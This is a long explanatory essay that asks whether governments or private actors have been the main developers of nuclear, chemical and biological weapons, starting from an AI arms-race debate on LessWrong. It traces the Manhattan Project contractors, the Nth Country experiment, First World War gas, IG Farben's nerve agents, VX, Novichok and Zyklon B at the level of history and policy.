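# Are governments or private actors more likely to develop catastrophic weapons? The evidence from nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

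## What does the claim say, and what counts as a government or a private weapon?

A single attack with a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon can kill more people than one with ordinary arms. Every nuclear arsenal has belonged to a state, as has almost every large chemical or biological weapons programme. People who debate how to control dangerous technology often draw different conclusions from this history. Some conclude that governments are the actors to fear. Others reply that private groups lacked only the money, the motive or the legal freedom to do the same, and may eventually gain them.

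Brian Tomasik wrote that governments "have had monopolies on weapons of mass destruction" and "have been the primary developers thereof". He was replying to comments on his essay *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013) on LessWrong, a forum that often discusses artificial intelligence (AI). He had given governments a decent chance of building human-level AI first, and some readers doubted that governments were any good at innovative software. Tomasik answered that AI was unlike normal software because it threatened national security.

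"Monopoly" is the stronger of those two descriptions because it means that nobody else had the weapons, while a primary developer may have had minor rivals. If a single private group makes a nerve agent, governments no longer have a monopoly, but they are still the primary developers.

Other participants in the thread *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* disputed another contrast Tomasik had drawn. He thought AI was inherently dual-use, meaning that it has both peaceful and harmful applications, whereas nobody wanted nuclear, chemical or biological weapons except for their strategic value. One reader replied that nuclear technology is also dual-use, since people are glad to have nuclear power. Another wrote that a private person with modest equipment could make simple chemical weapons, and that nerve agents are harder but feasible. He added that chemical weapons do not work very well,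 and that practical problems explain the general restraint in using them as much as moral objections do. He cited Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The attack caused about as many casualties as a small or medium-sized bomb would have, but required far more expertise and coordination. He said he was unsure about biology.

These are forum comments, and nobody in the thread gave much evidence. But if private people can make at least some of these weapons, as the chemical example suggests, inability cannot be the whole reason private arsenals are missing.

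In another exchange in the thread, one participant granted that the US military had developed extremely powerful weapons, but objected that nobody could tell whether a market would have done it better, since weapons development offered no good comparison. The reply was that governments would prohibit private work on anything so threatening, just as they already prevent private sales of advanced arms. Both points seem right, and together they make it hard to forecast from the history, because where governments have outlawed private development, the lack of private weapons is little evidence of what private developers would have built.

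### Three claims that travel together

Tomasik's sentence is about the past. It is easy to hear two further claims in it, one about the future and one about what ought to happen:

- The origin claim: governments developed the catastrophic weapons that exist so far.
- The propensity claim: governments are more likely than private actors to develop the next one.
- The policy claim: governments alone should hold such technology.

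Someone in the LessWrong thread suggested a comparison with spaceflight, and rockets do show how the claims come apart. In 1980, governments had developed every rocket that had ever reached orbit, so the origin claim was true of rockets. Anyone who inferred that governments would also lead the later generations would have been wrong: SpaceX, a private company, now launches more rockets into orbit than any government does. And few people think that states alone should own rockets. (SpaceX grew partly on government contracts, so even this case is not a pure one.)

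The origin claim is a matter for historians. The propensity claim is a forecast, so supporting it requires explaining why private actors did not build these weapons and assessing whether those reasons still hold. Estimates of risk by type of actor are forecasts of this kind. The policy claim depends on a judgement about who would do less harm with the technology, and people who agree entirely about the past disagree about that.

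Tomasik leaned towards governments. In the revised text of the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), he suggested that a race between governments could easily be preferable to one among a dozen private developers, for whom compromise might be impossible. Maxwell Tabarrok took the opposite view in *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024). In a short passage on nuclear technology, he says that governments regulated it strictly and cracked down on civilian use, but still raced each other to build the most dangerous weapons in existence. Tabarrok accepts the origin claim and treats it as a reason to reject the policy claim.

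One reader objected that this would leave the gravest risks to firms, which care only about next quarter's profit. Tabarrok replied that firms are better than governments at taking future costs into account, because the price of an asset reflects what it will earn later. A retiring farmer, for example, will not exhaust his soil, because that would lower the price of his farm. A politician near the end of a final term has no such stake in the future. The reader thought that if representatives followed only self-interest, as this argument implies, democracy would be pointless.

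The farmer is a poor model for a weapons maker. A farm with good soil sells for more, but the people a weapon might kill are mostly strangers to the company that makes it, and its share price does not reflect their safety. Tabarrok conceded that firms' incentives are badly misaligned in important ways. His case therefore depends on whether governments can improve those incentives, and knowing who built the first bomb does not settle that.

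A rougher argument for the same side appears in a January 1997 mailing-list discussion, *Avoiding nuclear anarchy*. One participant wanted to keep very dangerous technologies away from anyone "not sufficiently responsible and careful". Another replied that governments had killed far more people in the twentieth century than private murderers had, usually their own citizens, so they should be the last to develop such technologies, yet they would enforce the ban. The comparison is fair but limited, because governments did most of that killing with guns, camps and hunger, so the total is a poor guide to how they handle weapons of mass destruction. Distrust of governments also doesn't show that anyone else would be a safer holder.

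The most unusual position comes from an undated essay on "private nukes" by the Center for a Stateless Society (C4SS), an anarchist think tank. The essay accepts both the origin claim and the propensity claim for nuclear weapons, arguing that only states, or corporations working for them, have the money or a motive to build one. It concludes that the world would be safer without states. Existing warheads might then fall into private hands, but the essay replies that guards can already lose or sell them while the state exists, which was a serious fear when the Soviet Union broke up. It adds that a thief would most likely use a warhead to put pressure on a state, so the existence of states adds to the danger. Neither reply is convincing, because warheads that can go missing under guard would be easier to steal without guards, and a thief might have motives unrelated to the state.

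### Which weapons count

A weapon of mass destruction is a nuclear, chemical, biological or radiological weapon that can kill large numbers of people at once. (A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.) Governments sometimes use the term more broadly. In December 2025, President Trump applied it to a drug in his order *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025). The order covers illicit fentanyl and its core precursors, the chemicals traffickers use to make it, according to remarks by the head of the US Drug Enforcement Administration (*Fentanyl Designated a Weapon of Mass Destruction*, 2025).

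FDD's *Trump Signs Executive Order Designating Fentanyl a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025) reproduces a passage in which the order attributes the making and distribution of fentanyl primarily to "organized criminal networks". If fentanyl counts as a weapon of mass destruction, private actors are the leading makers of one, and Tomasik's sentence becomes hard to defend even though the historical record is the same. But fentanyl kills its many victims one by one over years, and most of them are customers rather than the targets of an attack, so it falls outside the definition above.

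A catastrophic weapon is one whose use could kill at least thousands of people. Some weapons of mass destruction don't meet this definition, because the death toll depends on quantity and delivery as much as on the substance. Sarin is classed as a weapon of mass destruction, but a small quantity that a sect spreads badly is not catastrophic, even though an army might kill thousands with the same agent.

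A global catastrophe kills a substantial fraction of all people, which is a far higher threshold than the one for a catastrophic weapon. A tenth of the world's population, for example, is more than 800 million people. One atomic bomb dropped on a city meets the threshold for a catastrophic weapon but kills far too few people to be a global catastrophe.

Writers on this subject switch between these levels without saying so. Tabarrok is thinking of whole arsenals and the survival of humanity when he calls nuclear weapons the most "existentially risky" ever made, while the C4SS essay is mostly about what it takes to build a single device. A person could consistently believe that a private group might one day kill thousands and that, for now, only states could kill hundreds of millions.

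### Which actors count

The blog post *Destructive capacity of individuals and states* (2011) quotes a claim from the history book *Modern Times* that an individual, "however vicious", has a small capacity to destroy, while the state's is "almost limitless". The first commenter asked about corporations, and another replied that they generally have less potential for harm because they usually have rivals, whereas a government is always a monopoly. Competition may limit the harm companies do in markets, but that does not show what a company could build if it tried. The contrast between a lone individual and a state also leaves out sects, armed groups and criminal networks, which include many of the hard cases.

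A private actor is a company, armed group, sect, network or individual not acting on a government's orders. A state programme is weapons work that a government orders, pays for and controls, whoever carries it out. If an army hires a private chemical firm to fill shells to the army's design, that work is part of a state programme.

The test of orders, money and control avoids a problem in the C4SS essay, which treats large corporations as generally existing only under the state's protection. Taken far enough, that view makes the origin claim true by definition, because any firm big enough to build a bomb would count as part of the state. It would be just as bad to count every contractor as a private developer, since that would classify the largest government projects in history as private.

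Some cases are hybrids, in which state and private roles are mixed. A contractor may bring its own invention to the government and press for its adoption. An insider at a government laboratory may take material out for his own purposes. A smuggling network may supply governments for profit while officials in its home country ignore it. The stolen warhead that worries readers of the C4SS essay would also be a hybrid, built by a state and used by someone else. Hybrids need their own category, because anyone who assigns them all to one side without saying so can get whichever answer he likes.

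### What the law permits

A state monopoly means that only governments may lawfully possess or develop a weapon. Three treaties set most of the international law on this.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (opened for signature in 1968, in force since 1970) forbids the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 to give nuclear weapons to anyone, and forbids its other members to make or acquire them. The Biological Weapons Convention (opened for signature in 1972, in force since 1975) forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins in kinds or amounts that have no peaceful justification, or the means to deliver them as weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention (opened for signature in 1993, in force since 1997) forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any they have.

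Only the nuclear treaty accepts some governments as holders of the weapons, so it is the only one that resembles a state monopoly, and it limits that monopoly to five of its members. The biological and chemical conventions ban the weapons for everyone, since they bind governments and require them to stop people on their territory from doing what the conventions forbid. Most of the world's governments have therefore formally rejected the policy claim as it applies to biological and chemical weapons themselves.

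How far such promises change behaviour is a separate question. In the text hosted by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik counted the bans on biological and chemical weapons among many successful ones. He also quoted Ted Greenwood, who judged in 1986 that no agreement had ever held back a technological change that the United States wanted and was able to pursue. Greenwood was writing about nuclear arms control, so his judgement may not apply to biological or chemical weapons.

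### Four stages in the making of a weapon

The word "developed" in the origin claim can cover four stages, which different people can carry out: discovery of the agent or principle, weaponisation, production in quantity, and use. Weaponisation means turning a substance or physical effect into something a user can store, carry and set off on purpose.

Suppose that a university chemist finds a new poison while looking for a pesticide, a company works out how to make it by the tonne, army engineers design the shell, and a general gives the order to fire. People could disagree about who developed this weapon, because the chemist, the company and the army each have some claim to it. To avoid that dispute, we can ask the same four questions about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons: who made the initial discovery, who worked out how to produce the material in quantity, who designed the weapon,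 and who ordered its use.

Some of the earlier arguments don't answer each other because they are about different stages. The C4SS essay is about the cost of production and has little bearing on who makes the discoveries. The reader who thought simple chemical weapons were easy to make was talking about production on a very small scale, and his further point that they work badly was about use.

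## Who built nuclear weapons?

University scientists discovered the principle behind nuclear weapons, and governments have ordered and paid for every weapon built on it. Production is the only stage where people could reasonably disagree about who the builder was, because private companies did much of the construction and factory work, particularly in the United States. The US government ordered the only two nuclear attacks so far, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, which together killed more than 100,000 people.

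### Discovery

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for London, thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. He reasoned that if an element gave off two neutrons (uncharged particles from the nucleus of an atom) each time it absorbed one, a large enough lump of it would release energy faster and faster. He knew of no element that behaved this way, but he applied for a British patent in 1934 and then assigned it to the Admiralty, which ran the navy, to keep it secret. The *Patents and Designs Act 1907* allowed the inventor of an improvement in munitions to do this, and made the promise of secrecy binding even without payment.

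Szilard, a private individual, tried to own the principle and handed it to a state, but neither he nor the state could have built anything from his patent. Nobody had yet discovered fission, the splitting of heavy atoms on which every nuclear weapon depends, and his scheme relied on heavier kinds of neutron that physicists had not found. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, an online reference work, says that Szilard was not after profit. It also calls him the legally recognised inventor of the atomic bomb, which gives the patent too much credit. Perrin (1949), an official in Britain's atomic energy division, wrote to Szilard that the patent would be invalid in law and that the government had no interest in it. The Admiralty released it that year.

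Two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938 and published within weeks. Szilard then urged other physicists to withhold their results. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reports Katja Grace's finding that his efforts had limited or ambiguous success at best. Ptak (2008), a bookseller who reprints early British documents on the bomb, notes that the American journal *Physical Review* was still publishing papers on the subject well into 1940. Anyone with access to a good physics library could read the basic science, whether they worked for a company or a government.

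### How the idea reached governments

In the summer of 1939 Szilard and two other Hungarian émigrés, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt. It warned that uranium might make a new type of bomb possible and hinted that Germany was interested. Roosevelt appointed a committee that October, as the Department of Energy's *The Manhattan Project* recounts. The committee's first government funding, in February 1940, was $6,000.

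In Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees at Birmingham University, calculated in March 1940 that a uranium bomb could be small enough for an aircraft to carry. This prompted the government to form the MAUD Committee, whose 1941 report concluded that such a bomb was feasible and might be ready in time to affect the war. The report helped persuade American officials to move from research to construction. Britain, short of labour and within range of German bombers, later sent many of its scientists to join the American project.

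In both countries, scientists took the idea to the government before the government asked for it. They feared that Germany would get the bomb first, and only another government could do much about that.

### What the money bought

The US Army took charge in 1942, and the work became known as the Manhattan Project. By the end of 1945 it had cost $1,889,604,000, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, which is based on the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) puts this at about $30 billion in 2012 dollars. Employment peaked at 125,310 in mid-1944. Because workers came and went, well over 600,000 people took part in total, according to the National Park Service's *Science & Engineering of the Manhattan Project*.

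Most of this money went on fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Natural uranium contains very little of the useful kind, so a plant has to concentrate it, a process called enrichment. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so a reactor has to make it. Wellerstein puts the share spent on plants for these two materials at about 80%, against 4% for Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. The exact share depends slightly on what is counted. The enrichment plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State make up 74% of the total, or 82% with Oak Ridge's headquarters and central utilities.

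Brookings also gives an average cost of $5 billion per bomb in 1996 dollars, dividing spending up to August 1945 by the four devices the project had produced. This average is not the price of a bomb, because nearly three-quarters of the money went on plant rather than operations, and the plants could go on producing material for more bombs.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". Germany is the best evidence for this. Its physicists made mistakes, but Wellerstein thinks their understanding was not too far behind. In his view, it mattered far more that Germany never came close to turning laboratory work into industrial production.

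### What the companies did

Private firms built and ran most of the plants. DuPont, the chemical and explosives company, built and ran Hanford. At Oak Ridge, Union Carbide ran K-25, the largest enrichment plant, and Tennessee Eastman, a subsidiary of the photography company Eastman Kodak, ran another, Y-12. The government paid the costs and owned the plants and everything they made.

General Leslie Groves, the officer in charge, had to persuade some of these firms to take part. Tennessee Eastman's general manager at first declined because his company was already overstretched. According to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*, DuPont's engineers spent a week reviewing the research and concluded that regular production in 1945 was possible only under the most favourable assumptions, and unlikely even then. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says that DuPont's president,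 Walter Carpenter, agreed only after a call from Roosevelt.

DuPont's contract covered its costs and paid a fee of one dollar. The government got any patents and protected the company against losses and liabilities. DuPont had asked for the token fee because critics had called it a "merchant of death" for its munitions sales in the First World War, and its leaders feared being accused again. The Hagley archive's guide to the company's papers, *DuPont Company Manhattan Project records*, says that DuPont agreed solely for patriotic reasons. That is probably too generous, given how much concern for its reputation influenced the terms.

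Other contractors took a normal fee rather than a dollar. Y-12 (2012), in a history of the Oak Ridge site, describes an interim agreement that gave the engineering firm Stone and Webster $2.9 million, less than 1% of the construction cost, which was then estimated at $346 million.

DuPont insisted on complete control of the plutonium work, and the university scientists who had started it became subordinate to the company. Hanford still meets the government-control part of the test for a state programme, because DuPont controlled only engineering and management. It could not decide what Hanford was for, keep the plutonium or sell it to anyone else. The project's patent office had also recorded 5,600 inventions by the start of 1947, and the standard contract assigned the rights to the government.

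DuPont was willing to make bomb material for decades, but only when the government asked and took responsibility. By 1945 it probably knew more about making plutonium on a large scale than any other organisation, yet that September it asked Groves to find a replacement. It left Hanford in 1946, despite a plea from the Secretary of War. A company hoping to build a private nuclear business would have been unlikely to leave. In 1950 the government asked DuPont to build new reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina, and it accepted after President Truman confirmed in writing that national security required the work. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that the fee was again one dollar. DuPont ran the site until 1989.

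### The nine nuclear states

Nine countries now have nuclear weapons. In 1963, President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Historians usually cite the motives below, and most governments had more than one.

| State | First test | Main motive |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | Fear of a German bomb |
| Soviet Union, now Russia | 1949 | Matching the United States |
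| United Kingdom | 1952 | Great-power standing, and doubts about American help after Congress restricted the sharing of nuclear information in 1946 |
| France | 1960 | Independence from American protection, and status |
| China | 1964 | American nuclear threats during the 1950s |
| India | 1974 | China's bomb, and prestige |
| Israel | None acknowledged; probably armed by the late 1960s | Survival among hostile neighbours |
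| Pakistan | 1998 | India |
| North Korea | 2006 | Deterring the United States and protecting the regime |

Governments have mostly wanted the bomb because a rival had one, might get one, or had an army they could not match. Prestige also mattered, especially for France and India.

The abandoned programmes fit the same pattern, since many ended when the threat changed or an ally applied pressure. Sweden worked towards a bomb in the 1950s and gave up during the 1960s. The United States pushed South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on its protection, into stopping. Argentina and Brazil wound down their rival efforts as relations improved and civilians replaced their military governments. Iraq's programme ended with its defeat in 1991 and the inspections that followed. Libya bought much of its equipment from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan and gave up its programme in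 2003. Iran is harder to classify. US intelligence concluded that it halted weapons design in 2003, but Iran went on enriching uranium.

South Africa is the only state that has built nuclear weapons and then given them up. (Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine returned warheads inherited from the Soviet Union.) It completed six devices, which a state-owned arms company assembled. President F. W. de Klerk had them dismantled before telling parliament about them in 1993. He said that the programme had been a response to a Soviet threat in southern Africa and to Cuban troops in Angola, and that both threats had since receded. That explanation suited him, but many observers suspect that he left out another motive: the white government expected to hand over power and did not want its successor to have the bomb.

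### Could three physicists design a bomb?

In the early 1960s, American analysts worried that an unknown number of additional states might get the bomb, which was known as the "Nth country problem". The US government's weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, ran an experiment to find out how hard it would be for a newcomer to design one. The experiment lasted from May 1964 to April 1967, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019).

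The project began with two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. A third, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The physicists had to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" explosion using only published sources. They could use the laboratory's computers but no classified information. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which has published the surviving reports, they could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, in case a facial expression gave something away.

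They finished after about three person-years of work. Their design was too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aircraft or a truck, and it was detailed enough for a machine shop to work from. After their final briefing at Livermore, a weapons designer there told them that the bomb would have exploded with roughly the force of the Hiroshima bomb. They could have finished sooner with an easier design, but they passed it over partly because the harder one was more interesting. Two reviewers remarked that a real government might care more about quick results.

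The material was another matter. The experiment's report estimated that the plants needed to make the plutonium would cost about $60 million, with running costs of around $10 million a year and a staff of several hundred, and it named plutonium production as the major expense. This was far below what the Manhattan Project had spent, but vastly more than the salaries of two or three young physicists. The National Security Archive still regards access to fissile material as the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. (Whether a private firm could have found $60 million, and why it would have wanted to, are questions about money and motive that need separate treatment.)

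The result does not show that anyone can design a bomb. James Frank, the Livermore physicist who edited the report, doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded, since these were in the top quarter of American PhDs in the subject. They also produced only a design. *Weekly Document 8* (2012), a post on Wellerstein's blog, points out that a real builder would also have to produce the material, make the parts and assemble them without being killed. Much of that takes tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and from colleagues. Government censors have removed most of the technical content from the published reports, so outsiders have to rely on Livermore's judgment of how good the design was.

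Decades later, Selden thought a terrorist group could build a nuclear weapon if it were very capable technically and had "a lot of resources". He meant a group that already had plutonium or enriched uranium, which so far only states, and companies working under their supervision, have produced in quantity.

### Who could own the material

The United States had built the first atomic bombs, and its Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred anyone from making or possessing one without government authority. The Act created a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and gave it ownership of all fissile material in the country and nearly all the plants that could produce it. Companies could still run the plants, but only on the Commission's behalf.

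The Act also abolished patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons or for producing fissile material. Owners could apply for compensation, and *Slow Neutrons* records that one firm, G. M. Giannini & Co., did so over a neutron patent. The Act made weapon designs secret even if their author had never seen a government document. Dobson and his colleagues therefore needed security clearances to work from public libraries, because anything useful they wrote would immediately become an official secret.

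Congress relaxed the rules in 1954, when a new Atomic Energy Act let private companies own reactors under licence, though the government still owned the fuel. In 1964 Congress let licensed companies own fissile material too, mainly so that electricity companies could buy their own fuel. The government controls this material through licences and inspections. Private nuclear weapons are still banned, so the government has kept its monopoly on the bomb.

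No American statute specifically prohibited a private atomic bomb before 1946, so the law cannot explain why no company tried to build one in the first years after the discovery of fission. But the opportunity was short, because from September 1942, when the Army bought 1,250 tons of uranium ore, a private competitor would have had trouble finding uranium or physicists.

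## Who created chemical weapons, governments or chemical companies?

Most of the important chemical agents came from chemists who were not looking for weapons, several of whom worked for companies. Governments then chose to turn these discoveries into weapons, and they have ordered nearly all of the weapons' use. Companies ran many of the production plants, some of which they owned and some of which the state had paid for.

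Companies played a larger part in creating chemical weapons than nuclear weapons because many poison gases are closely related to ordinary commercial products. In 1914, factories already made chlorine for disinfecting water, and dye makers used phosgene, a deadlier gas, to make their dyes. Plutonium, by contrast, was not sold commercially in 1942.

### Gas in the First World War

Before the First World War, about half a dozen German companies, including Bayer, BASF and Hoechst, made almost 90% of the world's synthetic dyes. The largest firms together employed about a thousand chemists to make new dyes and drugs and test their effects. In August 1914 these companies expected to sell the army little except dye for uniforms, and they turned down a request from the Prussian War Ministry to make explosives. Then a German export ban and the British blockade cut them off from most of their customers.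 With their plants idle, they became much more interested in war work.

The first push for gas probably came from the army. In September 1914 Max Bauer, an officer at the Supreme Army Command, seems to have suggested chemical weapons to its chief, Erich von Falkenhayn, who set up a committee of officers, scientists and industrialists. Carl Duisberg, the head of Bayer, was a member, and by October he was testing irritants with the chemist Walther Nernst. Albrecht Schmidt, who had tried before the war to sell the navy a device for making chemical fog, began similar experiments at Hoechst. The aim at this point was to drive soldiers out of cover rather than to kill them. The army tried a sneezing powder on the Western Front that autumn and a tear gas on the Eastern Front in January 1915, but neither had much effect.

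The Western Front Association's *Professor Fritz Haber* gives Duisberg a larger role, describing him as urging the High Command to use gas from the start of the war and investigating poisons on his own initiative and at his own expense. Duisberg was certainly keen, but Bayer's experiments began after Bauer's suggestion and were part of the committee's work. That order of events does not fit the idea that industry talked a reluctant army into chemical warfare.

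Fritz Haber, who proposed the weapon that did work, directed the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physical Chemistry in Berlin, which the banker Leopold Koppel had endowed. He was a scientist, not a soldier or an industrialist, and had volunteered for service when war broke out. By early 1915 Falkenhayn wanted something lethal. According to Jones (2015), in *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War*, Haber then proposed releasing chlorine from cylinders and letting the wind carry it over the enemy's trenches. But in the account given by 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the war, Falkenhayn brought the idea to Haber. Most historians credit Haber, and neither account attributes the idea to a company.

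Chlorine released from cylinders suited Germany because the army was short of shells and German industry produced plenty of the gas. German officials could also claim that this method was legal, because the Hague Declaration of 1899 had banned only projectiles that spread asphyxiating gases.

Many senior officers disliked the plan, and Falkenhayn himself doubted that it would work. General Berthold von Deimling, whose troops faced the Belgian town of Ypres, agreed to try it. On 22 April 1915, after the wind had forced them to call off seven attempts, German troops opened 5,730 cylinders and released about 150 tons of chlorine along 6 kilometres of front. The gas reportedly killed about 1,000 soldiers and injured about 5,000, though wartime counts of gas casualties are unreliable. The defenders fled, but the High Command had so little faith in the weapon that it had no reserves ready to exploit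 the gap. (One of the scientists in Haber's gas units was Otto Hahn, who later discovered nuclear fission with Strassmann.)

Haber's institute soon became part of a state programme. From February 1916 it worked almost entirely for the military, which paid all its costs, and in 1917 it came under military command. It had about 2,000 staff by the end of the war.

The companies continued to help develop chemical weapons as well as supply the chemicals. Their laboratories made and tested hundreds of possible poisons, and in 1916 what was convenient for the companies apparently influenced which gas the army put in its shells. BASF, which had sold liquid chlorine since the nineteenth century, supplied the gas units. Mustard gas, which blisters the skin and lungs, shows how closely companies and government worked together. University chemists had described it decades earlier. Its German name, Lost,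 combines the names of Wilhelm Lommel, a Bayer chemist, and Wilhelm Steinkopf, who worked at Haber's institute. BASF and Bayer shared the production, the army filled the shells, and German gunners first fired them in July 1917.

Germany's enemies had weaker chemical industries, so their governments had to do more. The British military took two months to find a firm that could supply enough chlorine. France had relied on Germany for much of its chlorine, and a new government service oversaw the building of ten plants by 1917. The US Army tried private suppliers, was unhappy with them, and built its own complex at Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland. By the Armistice, American plants could make 900 tons of mustard gas a month, and the army planned to reach 4,000. Germany had made less than 8,000 tons in the whole war. Haber had warned in 1917 that Germany would have to win within a year, before the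 Allies could produce the same weapons. A strong private industry gave Germany a head start, but other governments could catch up quickly by spending enough.

The usual estimate is that gas caused about 1.3 million casualties in the war, of whom about 90,000 died. Russian soldiers make up more than half of those deaths, and the Russian figures are the least reliable. Even if the total is right, gas caused only about 1% of military deaths.

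Bayer and Hoechst were far more willing to work on weapons than DuPont, which General Groves had to persuade to build Hanford. They offered ideas as well as factories. But they were developing gas at the German army's request, and there is little sign that they would have gone beyond irritants if Falkenhayn had not wanted a lethal gas.

### How insecticide research led to nerve agents

In 1925 Bayer, BASF, Hoechst and several other firms merged to form IG Farben, then the largest chemical company in Europe. Gerhard Schrader, one of its chemists, was looking for better insecticides in December 1936 when he made a compound that turned out to be extremely poisonous to people. The compound, later called tabun, was the first nerve agent. Nerve agents disable an enzyme that allows muscles to relax, and victims die because they can no longer breathe.

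A research student at the University of Rostock made a close relative of tabun in 1898, but nobody seems to have noticed how toxic it was. IG Farben noticed tabun's toxicity because it tested new compounds on living things. A firm looking for insecticides this way is likely to come across human poisons too, since insects and people depend on some of the same enzymes.

A German decree of 1935 required companies to report inventions of possible military value. IG Farben sent the army a sample of tabun in 1937, and Schrader went to Berlin to demonstrate it. The army made the work secret. In 1938 Schrader's team found sarin, which is more poisonous than tabun. He was still working on pesticides, but by then everyone involved knew what the army wanted, so sarin is harder to describe as an accident. It is named after the people credited with discovering it, including Schrader and Otto Ambros, a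 senior IG Farben manager. Richard Kuhn, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, discovered a third agent, soman, in 1944 while doing research for the army at an institute in Heidelberg.

The army paid for a tabun factory at Dyhernfurth in Silesia, now Brzeg Dolny in Poland. A state holding company owned the site, and Anorgana, a subsidiary of IG Farben, ran it. Work on the plant started around the end of 1939, but tabun was so dangerous to handle that production did not begin until 1942. The plant made roughly 12,000 tons before the Soviet army arrived in early 1945. Prisoners from the Gross-Rosen concentration camp did some of the most dangerous work.

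Formally, this arrangement was much like Hanford's, where the state owned the plant and a company provided the engineers. But IG Farben had also discovered the product, so there is a strong case for crediting it with two of the four stages, discovery and production. The army led weaponisation, and Hitler kept the decision about use.

Germany never used tabun or sarin in battle, most likely because it feared retaliation. Ambros later said that Hitler asked him in May 1943 what the Allies had, and that he replied they could probably make tabun too, and in larger quantities, because the underlying chemistry had appeared in open journals. If he said this, he was wrong about what they knew, because the Western Allies learned of tabun only in April 1945, when they examined captured German ammunition. The account also served his interests, since the Allies were about to put him on trial. Hitler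 had reason to fear retaliation even without Allied tabun, because Britain and the United States had large stocks of older gases and, by 1943, the bombers to drop them on German cities.

After Germany's defeat, Soviet engineers dismantled the Dyhernfurth plant and shipped it to the Soviet Union, while Britain and the United States seized thousands of tons of tabun weapons. All three governments then concentrated on other nerve agents, especially sarin. Within ten years, knowledge of nerve agents had spread from a company laboratory to four states, including Germany.

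### From amiton to VX

Something similar then happened in Britain, in peacetime and under an elected government. In the early 1950s Ranajit Ghosh, a chemist at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), the country's largest chemical company, discovered a new group of insecticides. ICI began selling one of them, amiton, as Tetram in 1954, but soon withdrew it because it was too dangerous to handle.

ICI had also passed the compound to Porton Down, the British government's chemical warfare establishment. Scientists there saw that it belonged to a new family of nerve agents, which could kill through the skin and remained dangerous for much longer than sarin. Britain shared the finding with the United States and Canada, and government scientists examined related compounds until they settled on the one now called VX. Britain gave up its offensive chemical programme in 1956 and never made VX in quantity.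 The United States produced it in quantity from 1961 to 1968 at an army plant in Newport, Indiana, which the FMC Corporation ran under contract.

Amiton is a clearer example than tabun of a company discovering a weapon by accident. No decree for war preparation prompted the research, and ICI put amiton on sale to farmers before any government had turned it into a weapon. If ICI had stayed out of insecticides, governments would probably still have had V-agents a little later, because Schrader, by then back at Bayer, and Lars-Erik Tammelin, a Swedish defence scientist, were finding similar compounds at around the same time.

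VX has killed very few people, although the United States made thousands of tons of it. Its best-known victim is Kim Jong Nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader. Two women poisoned him at Kuala Lumpur airport in 2017, and the US government held North Korea responsible.

### Novichok

Chemists at a Soviet state institute, GosNIIOKhT, developed the Novichok agents from the 1970s onwards under a secret military programme. According to Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist there who revealed the work in 1992, the programme aimed to produce more powerful nerve agents whose ingredients could pass as ordinary industrial chemicals. The agents had no commercial origin, and the state was responsible for all of the first three stages.

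Novichok shows that a state can find a new agent by deliberate search, without private companies. But it doesn't show whether states are better at this than firms, because the Soviet Union had no private chemical companies. Any Soviet discovery, even one made by someone looking for insecticides, would have come from a state laboratory.

Governments have blamed Russia for the known attacks in recent years. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, delivered to the treaty's members in November 2026, repeated British charges that Russian operatives used Novichok in England in 2018, leading to the death of Dawn Sturgess, a member of the public, and that a related agent poisoned the opposition politician Alexei Navalny in 2020. Russia denies both charges. Both attacks were assassination attempts, and each needed only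 a very small quantity of the agent.

### Zyklon B

The deadliest use of a poison gas involved Zyklon B, a pesticide that any fumigation business could buy to kill lice and other insects in buildings, ships and clothing. Chemists at Degesch, a German pest-control company, developed it in the early 1920s. Degesch had grown out of wartime pest-control work that Haber helped to organise, and by the 1930s IG Farben and another chemical firm, Degussa, held most of its shares.

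In 1941 the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the concentration camps, began killing prisoners at Auschwitz with Zyklon B, which it already used for delousing. About 1.1 million people died at the camp, roughly ten times the usual estimate for all gas deaths in the First World War. Most of them were Jews whom the SS murdered in gas chambers.

The SS used Zyklon B as it came from the supplier, so there was hardly any weaponisation in the military sense. The state contributed the gas chambers, the trains, the guards and the decision to kill. Classifying Zyklon B as private because of who invented and made it would miss almost everything that made mass murder possible.

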